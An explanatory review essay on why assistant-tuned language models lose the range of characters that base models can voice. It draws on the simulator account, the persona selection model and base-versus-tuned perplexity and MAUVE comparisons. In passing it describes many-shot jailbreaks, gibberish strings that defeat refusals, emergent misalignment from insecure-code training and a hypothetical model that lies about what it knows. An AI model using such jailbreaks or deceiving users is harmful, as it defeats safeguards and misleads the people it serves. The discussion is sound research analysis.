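# Loss of persona range in assistant-tuned language models

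## Base models, tuned models and the characters they write

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the passage, and repeating the process. Developers build the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model to follow instructions and to answer as a helpful assistant, which produces a tuned model.

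A base model continues a sermon in the voice of a preacher and a teenager's forum post in the voice of a teenager. A tuned model tends to sound like one courteous, well-informed person, and that voice often shows through when a user asks for a different one. A persona is the speaker or character whose voice, knowledge and values a passage of output expresses. A model's persona range is the variety of personas it can voice recognisably and well. This range matters to novelists, to researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and to researchers who test chatbots on simulated customers.

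### Why prediction rewards knowing who is writing

Pretraining adjusts a model to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The model isn't told who wrote each text, but inferring the author can lower its loss. Suppose two people post equally often on a forum. One closes her requests with "ty" eight times in ten and with "thank you" otherwise, and the other does the reverse. A model that ignores who is posting can at best give each closing a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that has inferred from the earlier lines which of the two is writing can give 0.8 to that person's usual closing, which lowers its average loss to 0.50. Because training lowers loss over the whole corpus, it favors inferring many traits of a writer, including spelling, temper, politics and expertise.

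Writing fiction requires the same of a model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, includes a passage completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and in the completion he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda does not know.

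Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this into a formula. Let c be the context so far, u the next utterance, and z the hidden state of the speaker: beliefs, mood, goals. Then, writing their integral as a sum,

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c), summed over z.

Kang and colleagues' formula describes drawing a speaker who fits the context, then drawing something that speaker would say. A short context leaves many speakers possible, so the output varies. A long, specific context narrows them down, and fixing the speaker this way is called binding. An age and an occupation bind very little because thousands of people fit them, and two runs from the same short description may well produce people who contradict each other. Kang and colleagues do not count that as a model error. Their formula describes an ideal in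 which the corpus represents human writing fairly and training has converged, and they concede that real corpora have their own biases. The simulator account of language models, which separates the model from the character it is generating at the moment, starts from the same observation.

### From base model to assistant

A base model can play an assistant to some extent. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and others placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, and the model continued in the same style. In that setup, the assistant is one of many personas the model can play, and the model plays it because of the prompt. Post-training changes the model's weights so that it plays the assistant without those examples.

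Assistant tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In preference tuning, which comes next, people or other models compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes these three steps as the basic pipeline. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a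 program can check the answer.

Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text, but from a much narrower body of it. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of outputs that score well, and Kang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this concentrated output on uniform, assistant-like phrasing. In their formula, the personality part of z stops depending on the context c, so the model answers as the same character whichever one the context suggests.

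"Post-training" covers a variety of recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several models whose developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each one. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning came before DPO, and a final alignment stage followed. OLMo 3 7B has two lines of post-training from one base model, and a third version that went straight to reinforcement learning without supervised examples. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study at which stage a model's range of voices narrows. This is not possible for many models. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, points out that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, has no published base model to compare it with.

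Some of the narrowing is deliberate. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, describes in *Lecture 13* of his course how Anthropic added "character training" with Claude 3 to give the assistant traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. He also notes that there was very little public research on such methods by mid-2026, so outsiders can seldom tell which features of a default voice its makers chose and which were accidental.

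All of this training uses a fixed chat format. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes three roles in a conversation: a system turn with background instructions, user turns with the human's messages, and assistant turns with the model's replies. Special markers open and close each turn, and the model receives the conversation as a single string of text. It starts generating after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and stops when it produces the closing marker. In the lecture's example, the system turn asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. Because the assistant turns have been in the assistant's voice throughout post-training, a user who wants a pirate is asking the assistant to play one.

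### One request in two forms

Suppose somebody wants a forum post by a hospital porter on night shifts who is fed up with the new rota. For a base model, the request has to look like the beginning of the thing itself:

> Hospital Support Staff Forum › Nights › NEW ROTA
> Posted by nightporter_dave, 04:12
> so they've changed it again and nobody thought to

For a tuned model it is an order:

> Write a forum post by a hospital porter on night shifts who is fed up with the new rota. Keep it informal.

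The first form gives the model evidence about the speaker, including the hour, the lower case and the username, while the second describes him and leaves the model to work out how such a man would sound. The first also takes more work to write. Course slides from Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* list the need to think about what a document would look like among the problems of pure prediction.

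Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, set out to generate machine-written counterparts to 500 English texts. They gave base models only the first 500 words of each text. Tuned models also needed a system prompt, which began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style". Without it, the models tended to respond as the assistant, analysing or summarising the passage or answering questions about it. When the team imitated ChatGPT's own system prompt and put the instruction to continue before the passage, they got about half the text they wanted and a high rate of refusals, so they had to move the instruction to the end.

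Kang and colleagues used base and tuned models to simulate a person booking a restaurant in Cambridge. The base model saw the person's goal, the dialogue so far and a bare label marking the person's next turn. The tuned model saw the same dialogue wrapped in instructions to continue as the user and output only the next utterance. In one dialogue, the real person's next question was about colleges to visit. The base version of Mistral Small 24B wrote "Awesome! Well done. Can you find for me a college attraction in cambridge." The tuned version first asked whether the restaurant could accommodate large groups, although the booking service had already confirmed a table for eight. One example can't establish a general difference between the models. In nearly all such comparisons, the prompt also changes along with the model, so some of any gap may come from the wording of the instruction.

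### Perplexity and LLM judges

Researchers use perplexity to measure how well a model's probabilities fit what people write. If a model gives the four tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, each given the tokens before it, the log-likelihood of the reply is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 − 4.61 = −9.21. The average negative log-likelihood is 9.21 / 4 = 2.30 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 10, the same as if the model had given equal probability to ten tokens at every step. One very improbable token can double the perplexity, which would have been 5 here if the model had given the last token 0.16 instead of 0.01.

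Perplexity is most informative when a model scores both human writing and its own. On Reddit comments, Kang and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human comments and 16.5 on its own. The tuned version had a perplexity of 32.2 on human comments and 2.8 on its own, so it predicted its own comments far better than human ones. However, calculating perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and the result cannot show whether a reader would recognise the character.

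To assess whether a model stays in its persona, most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies the output of other models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to sort replies into three categories: fully in the role, somewhat in the role while still identifying as an AI, or not in the role. Judges are cheap and fast, and they can agree well with people on clear-cut questions. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) compared a judge with a human coder, both blind to the experimental condition. Their kappa was 0.80 on whether an agent had stopped treating its assigned persona as itself, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

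Model judges can go wrong in several ways. Their categories may not fit the material. When Fraile Navarro asked agents directly who they were, some gave answers along the lines of Paul with Claude Opus 4.5 "under the hood", and his predetermined scheme had no clear category for a reply that named both. He had to add a second coding for which of the two the "I" referred to, though the main contrast held. A judge may also reward the wrong thing. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training against a judge's score made the model worse at predicting what real people had said. They also describe a subtler problem that affects human judges as much as model judges. Judges who see one reply at a time prefer the most typically human one, so a simulator that always produces that reply will score higher than actual people, whose replies vary, and the judge will not notice the lack of variety. This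 problem is especially serious for a study of persona range, and it is a good reason to use measures that compare whole sets of replies.

### Two movements called drift

The literature uses "persona drift" for two things that run in opposite directions.

From here on, persona drift means only a model's movement away from the assistant character when that character is wanted, which is how Lu and colleagues use the term. They found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that press the model to reflect on its own processes, push it out of its default character and sometimes into harmful replies, while bounded tasks and coding questions keep it in character. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models from 10 organisations, reports movement away from the assistant's manner during long coding sessions too, so the length of a session may matter as well as its subject.

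Sometimes the user wants a character and the model does not stay in it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Judges who had not seen the persona instructions rated 18 symptoms after every fourth turn. Leins and colleagues use "drift" to mean departure from the assigned student. When the assistant's tone, values or knowledge come back, the right term is assistant-voice leakage. Their scale does not quite establish leakage, since a student whose symptoms fade has not necessarily begun to sound like an assistant.

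The confusion is serious enough that both camps cite the same experiment. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Leins and colleagues present this as loss of an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) presents it as movement away from the personality the provider specified.

Fraile Navarro's case is a clear example of leakage. In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The program around the model supplied Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started but, because of a software fault, dropped it whenever the session resumed. In Fraile Navarro's reconstruction, agents without the description failed in 37 of 40 sessions, and agents that kept it failed in none of 20. Some agents that had lost the description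 chatted normally but answered "Claude" when asked who they were, even though they could still read the earlier conversation as Paul. The surrounding program's own long system prompt stayed in place and may have contributed, so the result cannot be attributed entirely to training. The case also involves only one model and one persona.

### Gone, or only harder to reach

When Fraile Navarro restored the description, Paul came back in 10 of 10 sessions. A hopeful reading is that the other voices are still in the model, and tuning has only made the assistant the persona it returns to. Lu and colleagues offer some support for this. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks how assistant-like the current persona is, and when they ran the same analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main ways characters differ were nearly identical. They conclude that post-training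 "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. But for this comparison, the base model processed text that the tuned model had written. The result shows that both versions represent the differences between characters, but not whether the tuned model can still write those characters as well as the base model can.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) moves from whether models register a persona to how they behave. The researchers pruned Llama 2 13B down to the connections most active for a given persona, and on a test of wealth-seeking the tuned model scored 70.5 per cent against the base model's 66.0. They infer that tuning mostly changes surface habits and leaves the pathways for different personas largely intact. However, giving wealth-seeking answers is very different from writing in a character's voice, and with another pruning method the gap between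 the two models was half a point.

Kang and colleagues take the more pessimistic view, that post-training removes a base model's flexibility to adopt whichever persona the context suggests. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model could keep an accurate internal picture of many speakers and still be unable to write as most of them. If the range of characters is only harder to reach, better prompts or direct changes to the activations should bring a tuned model's characters up to the standard of its own base model, for villains and particular authors as well as pirates. If the range is gone, the remedies are further training or using a base model that is still available.

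## The simulator account of what tuning removes

Whether tuning hides or destroys a model's other characters depends on how the tuned model comes to have one usual character. The best-developed explanation is the simulator account, which several writers worked out between 2022 and 2026, first for base models and then for chatbots.

### The network and the characters it writes

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the account in a 2022 essay called "Simulators", which distinguishes a language model from the characters it generates. The network has learned a general rule for how text continues. When it runs on a prompt, it generates characters, and it is the characters that have goals and opinions. janus called the network the simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared the two to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. People were then arguing about whether GPT-3, which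 OpenAI had released in 2020, was an agent with goals or an oracle that tries to give true answers. janus thought both sides were confusing the network with what it writes. On this account, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows only that the character set up by that prompt got the question wrong, just as a student failing an exam is not a failure of the laws of physics.

On the simulator account, a model trained on prediction can write people of any intelligence and with any goals, if it is capable enough to predict them. Training does not reward it for making a foolish person wiser than they were.

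Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up janus's idea to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They like the term "role-play" but warn that it suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. They compare a chatbot to an improviser, because the model keeps a distribution of characters that fit the dialogue so far and narrows it as the dialogue continues. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up and asks what object it was thinking of. If the user regenerates the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well, which a player who had picked an object at the start couldn't do. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this effect would vanish if the model wrote its choice down in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write hidden reasoning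 before they reply.

### What the assistant is

These writers largely agree about the simulator and disagree about the assistant.

Shanahan and colleagues mostly discuss a base model that a prompt has turned into a chatbot. In their account, the assistant is a role like any other, and the model has no true self behind it. When a user coaxes a chatbot into making threats, the model is playing another character. The paper mentions fine-tuning only briefly, to say that the guardrails it adds can also make a model less creative.

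Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' Simulators*, describes ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. In a passage quoted in the RLHF Book course, he claims that a simulator punished for playing bad characters ends up as one that "only ever simulates one character". The course's own summary makes the milder claim that post-training selects one default character. Under that version, the model could still play other characters, so tuning would not eliminate its persona range.

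Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues in *the void* (2025) that developers left the assistant character mostly undefined. A base model can write a preacher because its corpus is full of preachers, but when developers first asked for a helpful AI assistant, the corpus contained none. The model had only a short description and some sample dialogue, so it had to make up the rest, such as what the assistant finds funny or what it wants when nobody is asking it for anything. The essay's title refers to this gap. Later models could fill some of it from what people had written about earlier chatbots, including predictions that such systems would turn against their makers. If this is right, the assistant may sound bland partly because so little of its character was specified. In April 2026 nostalgebraist added, as a subjective observation, that assistant personas seemed increasingly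 incoherent, which conflicts with the view that tuning fixes a model on one well-defined character.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in February 2026, is the fullest attempt to explain tuned models in these terms. In this account, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over characters. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about the assistant's character, making the assistant a little more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The result is still a distribution, so the assistant can vary from one conversation to the next.

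The best support for the simulator account comes from cases where narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. On the persona selection model, this is because someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. A list of bird names could hardly teach a model to write in a nineteenth-century voice, so the model must already have been able to adopt one easily.

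### Odds for and against a character

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy experiment in which a network has to infer what kind of author is writing. Andreas invented an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article contains ten propositions by a single author and does not name its author. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third, close to the even split in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author in 98 per cent of fresh articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

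Andreas then set the network's starting state to its average for the first kind of author, and 89 per cent of what it wrote expressed the beliefs of that kind of author. If the simulator account is right, assistant tuning does something similar on a huge scale, keeping the learned authors but changing which one the model starts from.

His description of real text has the same structure. A population of people with beliefs and desires write things, and the model learns the resulting mixture of text without ever seeing the people. The formula that Kang and colleagues use for simulated speakers condenses this:

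p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c), summed over z.

Here c is the context, u is the next utterance and z is the hidden speaker. The term p(z | c) is the weight the model gives each possible speaker after reading the context, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a given speaker would continue with u. To voice a character well, the model must be able both to give that speaker enough weight when the context calls for it and to write as that speaker would.

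Bayes' rule gives the weights. With two candidate speakers, the odds after reading the context are the odds before reading it (the prior odds) multiplied by how many times more likely one speaker is to produce the context than the other.

In this example with invented numbers, the next line can come from only two characters, the hospital porter complaining about his rota or the polite assistant. A base model starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the porter, a 20 per cent chance. Three sample lines from his earlier posts are then added to the context, and together they are 20 times likelier to come from the porter than from the assistant. The odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which gives the porter an 83 per cent chance of writing the next line.

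A tuned model might start with odds of 1 to 999 on the porter. The same three lines raise the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent, so roughly one continuation in fifty comes from the porter. To reach odds of 5 to 1, the model needs evidence that favours the porter by 5 × 999, or about 5,000 to 1.

The user can make up for a prior 250 times less favorable with six more lines, because evidence multiplies. If each line counts equally and three lines together provide evidence of 20 to 1, each line provides about 2.7 to 1, and nine lines provide 8,000 to 1. Real lines add less than this, since a fourth post without capital letters adds little to the first three.

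The model's own words also count as evidence about who is speaking. Andreas explains that a language model starts with no commitment to a speaker, and that each token it samples adds information about the speaker to the context. Suppose the tuned model has read nine lines, which put the probability of the porter at 89 per cent, and then happens to produce one reply in the assistant's voice. If that reply favors the assistant by 20 to 1, the probability of the porter drops to 29 per cent for the next reply. One lapse makes others more likely, so the model could keep a character through a short conversation but lose it in a long one.

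### A sharpened prior or broken conditioning

In the example, tuning changed only the starting odds. The tuned model still updates on the porter's lines by the same amount as the base model. The sharpened-prior hypothesis is that tuning works this way. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which a tuned model is the same predictor after seeing a great deal of evidence about who is speaking. They consider this version somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence.

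The alternative is broken conditioning, in which tuning has damaged the updating, so p(z | c) no longer depends on c and the model gives the assistant the same weight whatever it reads. Kang and colleagues believe roughly this happens to the personality part of z. The table shows the porter's chances in each case, using the invented numbers from above.

| Sample lines in the context | Base model | Tuned model, sharpened prior | Tuned model, broken conditioning |
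|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 89% | 0.1% |

With three lines in the context, a model with a sharpened prior and a model with broken conditioning both appear to fail, and a study that tried only one short prompt would have trouble telling them apart. Adding lines reveals the difference. On a graph of the logarithm of the odds against the number of lines, a sharpened prior lowers the starting point but leaves the slope unchanged, while broken conditioning makes the graph flat. A tuned model could also fall between the two. If it gave each line half its proper weight, it would need about 17 lines to reach odds of 5 to 1, and a user might reasonably give up before then.

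If the prior is sharp, longer and better-chosen samples should bring the porter back, whereas if conditioning is broken, no prompt will help much. Many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests until the model agrees to one, look like a sharp prior outweighed by a large amount of evidence. They show that the assistant's conduct can change a lot, but not that the assistant can become a porter.

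The chat format makes the test harder to run. When a user pastes the porter's posts into a message and asks for another, the posts are evidence that the user wants an imitation, but much weaker evidence about who will write it, because an assistant who is good at imitation would produce similar lines. If each line favors the real porter over the imitating assistant by only 1.5 to 1, a tuned model that starts at odds of 1 to 999 needs about 21 lines to reach 5 to 1, even if it updates perfectly. Until then, the user gets an assistant's impression of a porter, which may be good enough for some purposes.

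One way around this is to run the tuned model outside the chat format, as Marks and colleagues did. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers, it continued with what looked like the rest of a data file in which that sentence was one entry, rather than a poem. They say that tuned models typically behave like base models in this setting, though they give no count. This fits the idea that tuning sharpens the model's prior over characters, mainly where the format calls for the assistant, as does Lu and colleagues' finding that base models already contain the direction separating the assistant from other characters.

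Their coin-flip experiment fits the simulator account less comfortably. Text in the user's turn describes a coin toss that will decide between two tasks, and breaks off just before the result. In one version, heads means calculating a dice probability and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias toward the outcome the assistant would prefer held across 50 variants, while the base version of the same model gave that outcome a probability of around half.

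The context already establishes that the speaker is the person tossing the coin, so a prior that favors the assistant doesn't explain the result by itself. It looks more like a change in the other term of the formula, p(u | c, z), with the assistant's preferences affecting how the model writes other characters. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. They also consider the possibility that the model has learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the assistant would wish. Either would be a problem for a novelist who needs things to go badly for a character. If this sort of leakage is common, a user could supply enough evidence to reach the right character and still get a version of him with the assistant's preferences.

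### Base models as a baseline

The account can make base models sound better than they are. Andreas begins with a model-written passage whose narrator says he never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, then recalls that she always made it for him when he was a child. The passage came from an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, so it isn't evidence against base models in particular. But Andreas treats such contradictions as failures to model a coherent author, and he concedes that real models infer authors much less cleanly than his toy network did.

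Base models also drift away from the persona they start with. During pretraining, a model predicts human text and never has to continue its own, so when it generates freely, a clumsy sentence becomes evidence about the writer and makes clumsier sentences more likely. The porter's complaint may turn into another user's reply or an advertisement. The mixture of personas is uneven from the start, since some people post every day and most people who have ever lived wrote nothing that reached the internet. Newer corpora also contain a good deal of chatbot output, which is why the invented base model gave the assistant odds of 4 to 1 before any text was given.

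A defender of the simulator account can answer most of this. The claim is only that a base model responds to its context more than its tuned version does. A few good sample lines can correct a lopsided prior. Wandering is even a sign that the conditioning works, since the model is reacting to everything on the page, including its own slips. The objection still has some force, because keeping the porter on the subject of his rota is a real gain from tuning, and a comparison with a base model measures distance from one particular corpus, not from actual people.

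Another objection to the word "simulator" is that it suggests the network contains a working model of a person. Learning to predict text doesn't guarantee such a model, and prediction is a different task from imitation. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Someone can write a convincing page by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model predicting the page has to factor each number as it appears, which is far harder, so it may never learn to and instead produce plausible-looking digits. Similarly, a model may learn how widows write without learning much about grief. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its simulacra, and present the vocabulary as a way to describe behavior. The mixture formula can be read the same way. It describes how a model's outputs should vary with its context,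 and that prediction can be tested without settling what the network represents.

### An assistant that is more than a character

If a tuned model is only a predictor playing a part, then evidence about the part should be enough to change it. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this account is complete, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the operating system view, in which the model has no aims of its own and any goals in its output belong to the characters it runs. At the other is the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network has alien goals and wears the assistant as a mask. In between, they describe a router, a simple mechanism that post-training adds for choosing which character to play. A router trained to keep users engaged could switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if no single character had that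 goal.

The middle of this range deserves serious consideration. Reinforcement learning can build skilled agents from scratch, as it did with chess and Go programs that never saw a human game, so the behavior it produces need not come from any character in a corpus. Researchers also disagree about how much models learn in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn novel encryption schemes rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch.

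Marks and colleagues reply that playing a character is the easiest way for a model to satisfy its post-training. Nearly all of that training consists of conversations, and it rewards answers that a helpful and knowledgeable person could have given. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, a later defence of janus's work, adds that reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to work on, which a prompted base model has to supply. Marks and colleagues also say that the persona selection model did not seem to become less predictive during 2025, when developers greatly scaled up post-training. This is their impression, and they work at a company that builds such models. They expect the argument that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities to weaken as post-training grows.

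For persona range, the shoggoth matters less than the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter, which even the operating system view allows. Such a filter would leave the characters intact but block some of what they would say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no assistant anywhere in the text. If a filter caused this, more evidence about the author would not help, because the model's estimate of the author is not what blocks the text. A filter would also affect some characters more than others. It might restrict a poisoner in a crime novel but would barely change a night porter.

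### Whether the account could be wrong

The simulator account is hard to refute because almost any output suits some character. Marks and colleagues run into this problem when they discuss behavior that doesn't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. Strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues explain both cases as the model trying to play the assistant and doing it badly. That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for any failure, so it doesn't rule much out.

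They illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical model that has learned two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows about nothing after 2020. The model's developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics. Or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is true of the character it is playing. A user who asked only about the Olympics couldn't tell which it had learned.

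Marks and colleagues say that their observations of tuned models outside the chat format give little evidence for choosing among their views. The coin-flip result supports this, since the shoggoth, the leaking assistant and the obliging storyteller can all account for it. The theory allows for a character in a story giving the wrong boiling point for water, because the author may have intended the mistake or not known better. Marks and colleagues say it would count against the theory if the author were using the digits to pass a secret message.

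The broad claim that a tuned model is always playing a character is probably too loose to test, but some narrower claims can be tested. Inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the insecure code, could have failed and didn't, although the persona selection model came after those experiments and so explains them in hindsight. A stricter test is whether tuning sharpens the model's prior or breaks its conditioning, because the two hypotheses predict different curves before any data is collected. This test requires giving a base model and its tuned version the same sample lines, in prompts that range from no text to far more than most users would paste in.

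## How closely base and tuned models match human speakers

To measure what models lose in tuning, Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their tuned versions: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. (8B means 8 billion parameters.) They gave both versions the same real dialogues, cut off just before a person's turn, and had each model write that turn eight times. They could then compare the models' turns with what the person actually said.

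The dialogues came from five collections. Reddit threads supplied 1,024 starting points, as did each of two logs of people using chatbots, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, where the models wrote the human's side. MultiWOZ, in which people make bookings and ask for local information, supplied 807. DialOp supplied 306, from conversations in which one person has private preferences for a day out and another plans the trip. Each model wrote about 33,000 turns. As in the Cambridge booking dialogue, base models received a bare transcript, and tuned models also received a short instruction.

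In one Reddit thread, a player of Team Fortress 2 defends a character class that other players resent, writing in lower case and mostly without apostrophes. Given a few of the player's short comments, the base version of Mistral Small matched their spelling and mood with "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better". The same model did worse with a WildChat user who had asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4 and received a vague answer. The user actually went on to ask "What version are you". The base model wrote "How can we make you the me?", and the tuned version wrote "What can you do?", which is good English but drops the user's question. These examples are hand-picked, so the comparison depends on the totals.

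### Perplexity on human turns and on the model's own

Kang and colleagues reason that a model that has learned how people write should have about the same perplexity on its own output as on human writing, because both would come from the same distribution. Equal perplexity isn't sufficient, though; perplexity on human turns also has to be low. A model that gave every token the same probability would have identical perplexity on any text, so it would pass the equality test while writing gibberish.

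The detailed results cover six of the seven pairs (Mistral 7B is missing). In all 30 combinations of pair and collection, the base version predicted the human turn better, with a lower perplexity. For Qwen2.5 14B on Reddit, perplexity rose from 12.9 to 32.2 after tuning, so the tuned version gave each human token about 40 per cent of the probability that the base version gave it, on average. At that rate, a 20-token comment is nearly 90 million times less probable under the tuned version.

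The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On the same Reddit comments, Mistral Small went from 10.7 to 13.4 after tuning, while Qwen3 8B went from 14.5 to 129.9. The tuned Qwen3 models usually write hidden reasoning before they answer, so some of their increase may come from placing a human comment where the reasoning would normally go. The Mistral Small result shows that a model can still predict human comments nearly as well after post-training as before.

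The base models' own output is less predictable than human writing. Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13 on Reddit users' text and 19 on its own, and on WildChat, Mistral Small had 3.6 on human text and 9.0 on its own. Kang and colleagues call this near-parity, which seems generous. Base models tend to compound their own mistakes, which probably explains part of the difference. Tuned models mostly err in the other direction and produce very predictable output, but on WildChat the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small also had a higher perplexity on their own turns than on human ones.

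### MAUVE: comparing whole sets of turns

Perplexity scores one turn at a time, while MAUVE measures how closely a whole set of model turns resembles a set of human turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. An embedding model converts each turn into a list of numbers, so that turns with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts the turns into groups, and the researchers count what share of each set falls into each group.

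Suppose that half of all human turns are follow-up questions and half are complaints, while a simulator only ever asks questions. Each of its turns is plausible, but half of what people do is missing. MAUVE detects this by mixing the two distributions and measuring how far each one is from the mixture. A mixture of nine parts simulator to one part human contains 95 per cent questions and 5 per cent complaints. The distance used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the human distribution is

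0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.05) = 0.83.

The simulator's distance is only ln(1 / 0.95) = 0.05. The human distance is large because of the missing complaints. If the simulator instead said things that people never say, its own distance would be large in mixtures that are mostly human. MAUVE repeats the calculation for every proportion, converts the distances into a curve, and reports the area under it, which is 1 for two identical sets.

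The table shows each pair's scores, with the base version first and the tuned version second.

| Pair | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
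| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.09 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.08 |

Base models score within the paper's headline range of 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two chatbot logs, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly ahead of its tuned version on the logs. On the two task-bound collections, base models score between 0.46 and 0.71. Both tuned Qwen2.5 models narrowly beat their bases on MultiWOZ. The base version is ahead in the other 28 comparisons, though by less than 0.01 in one of them.

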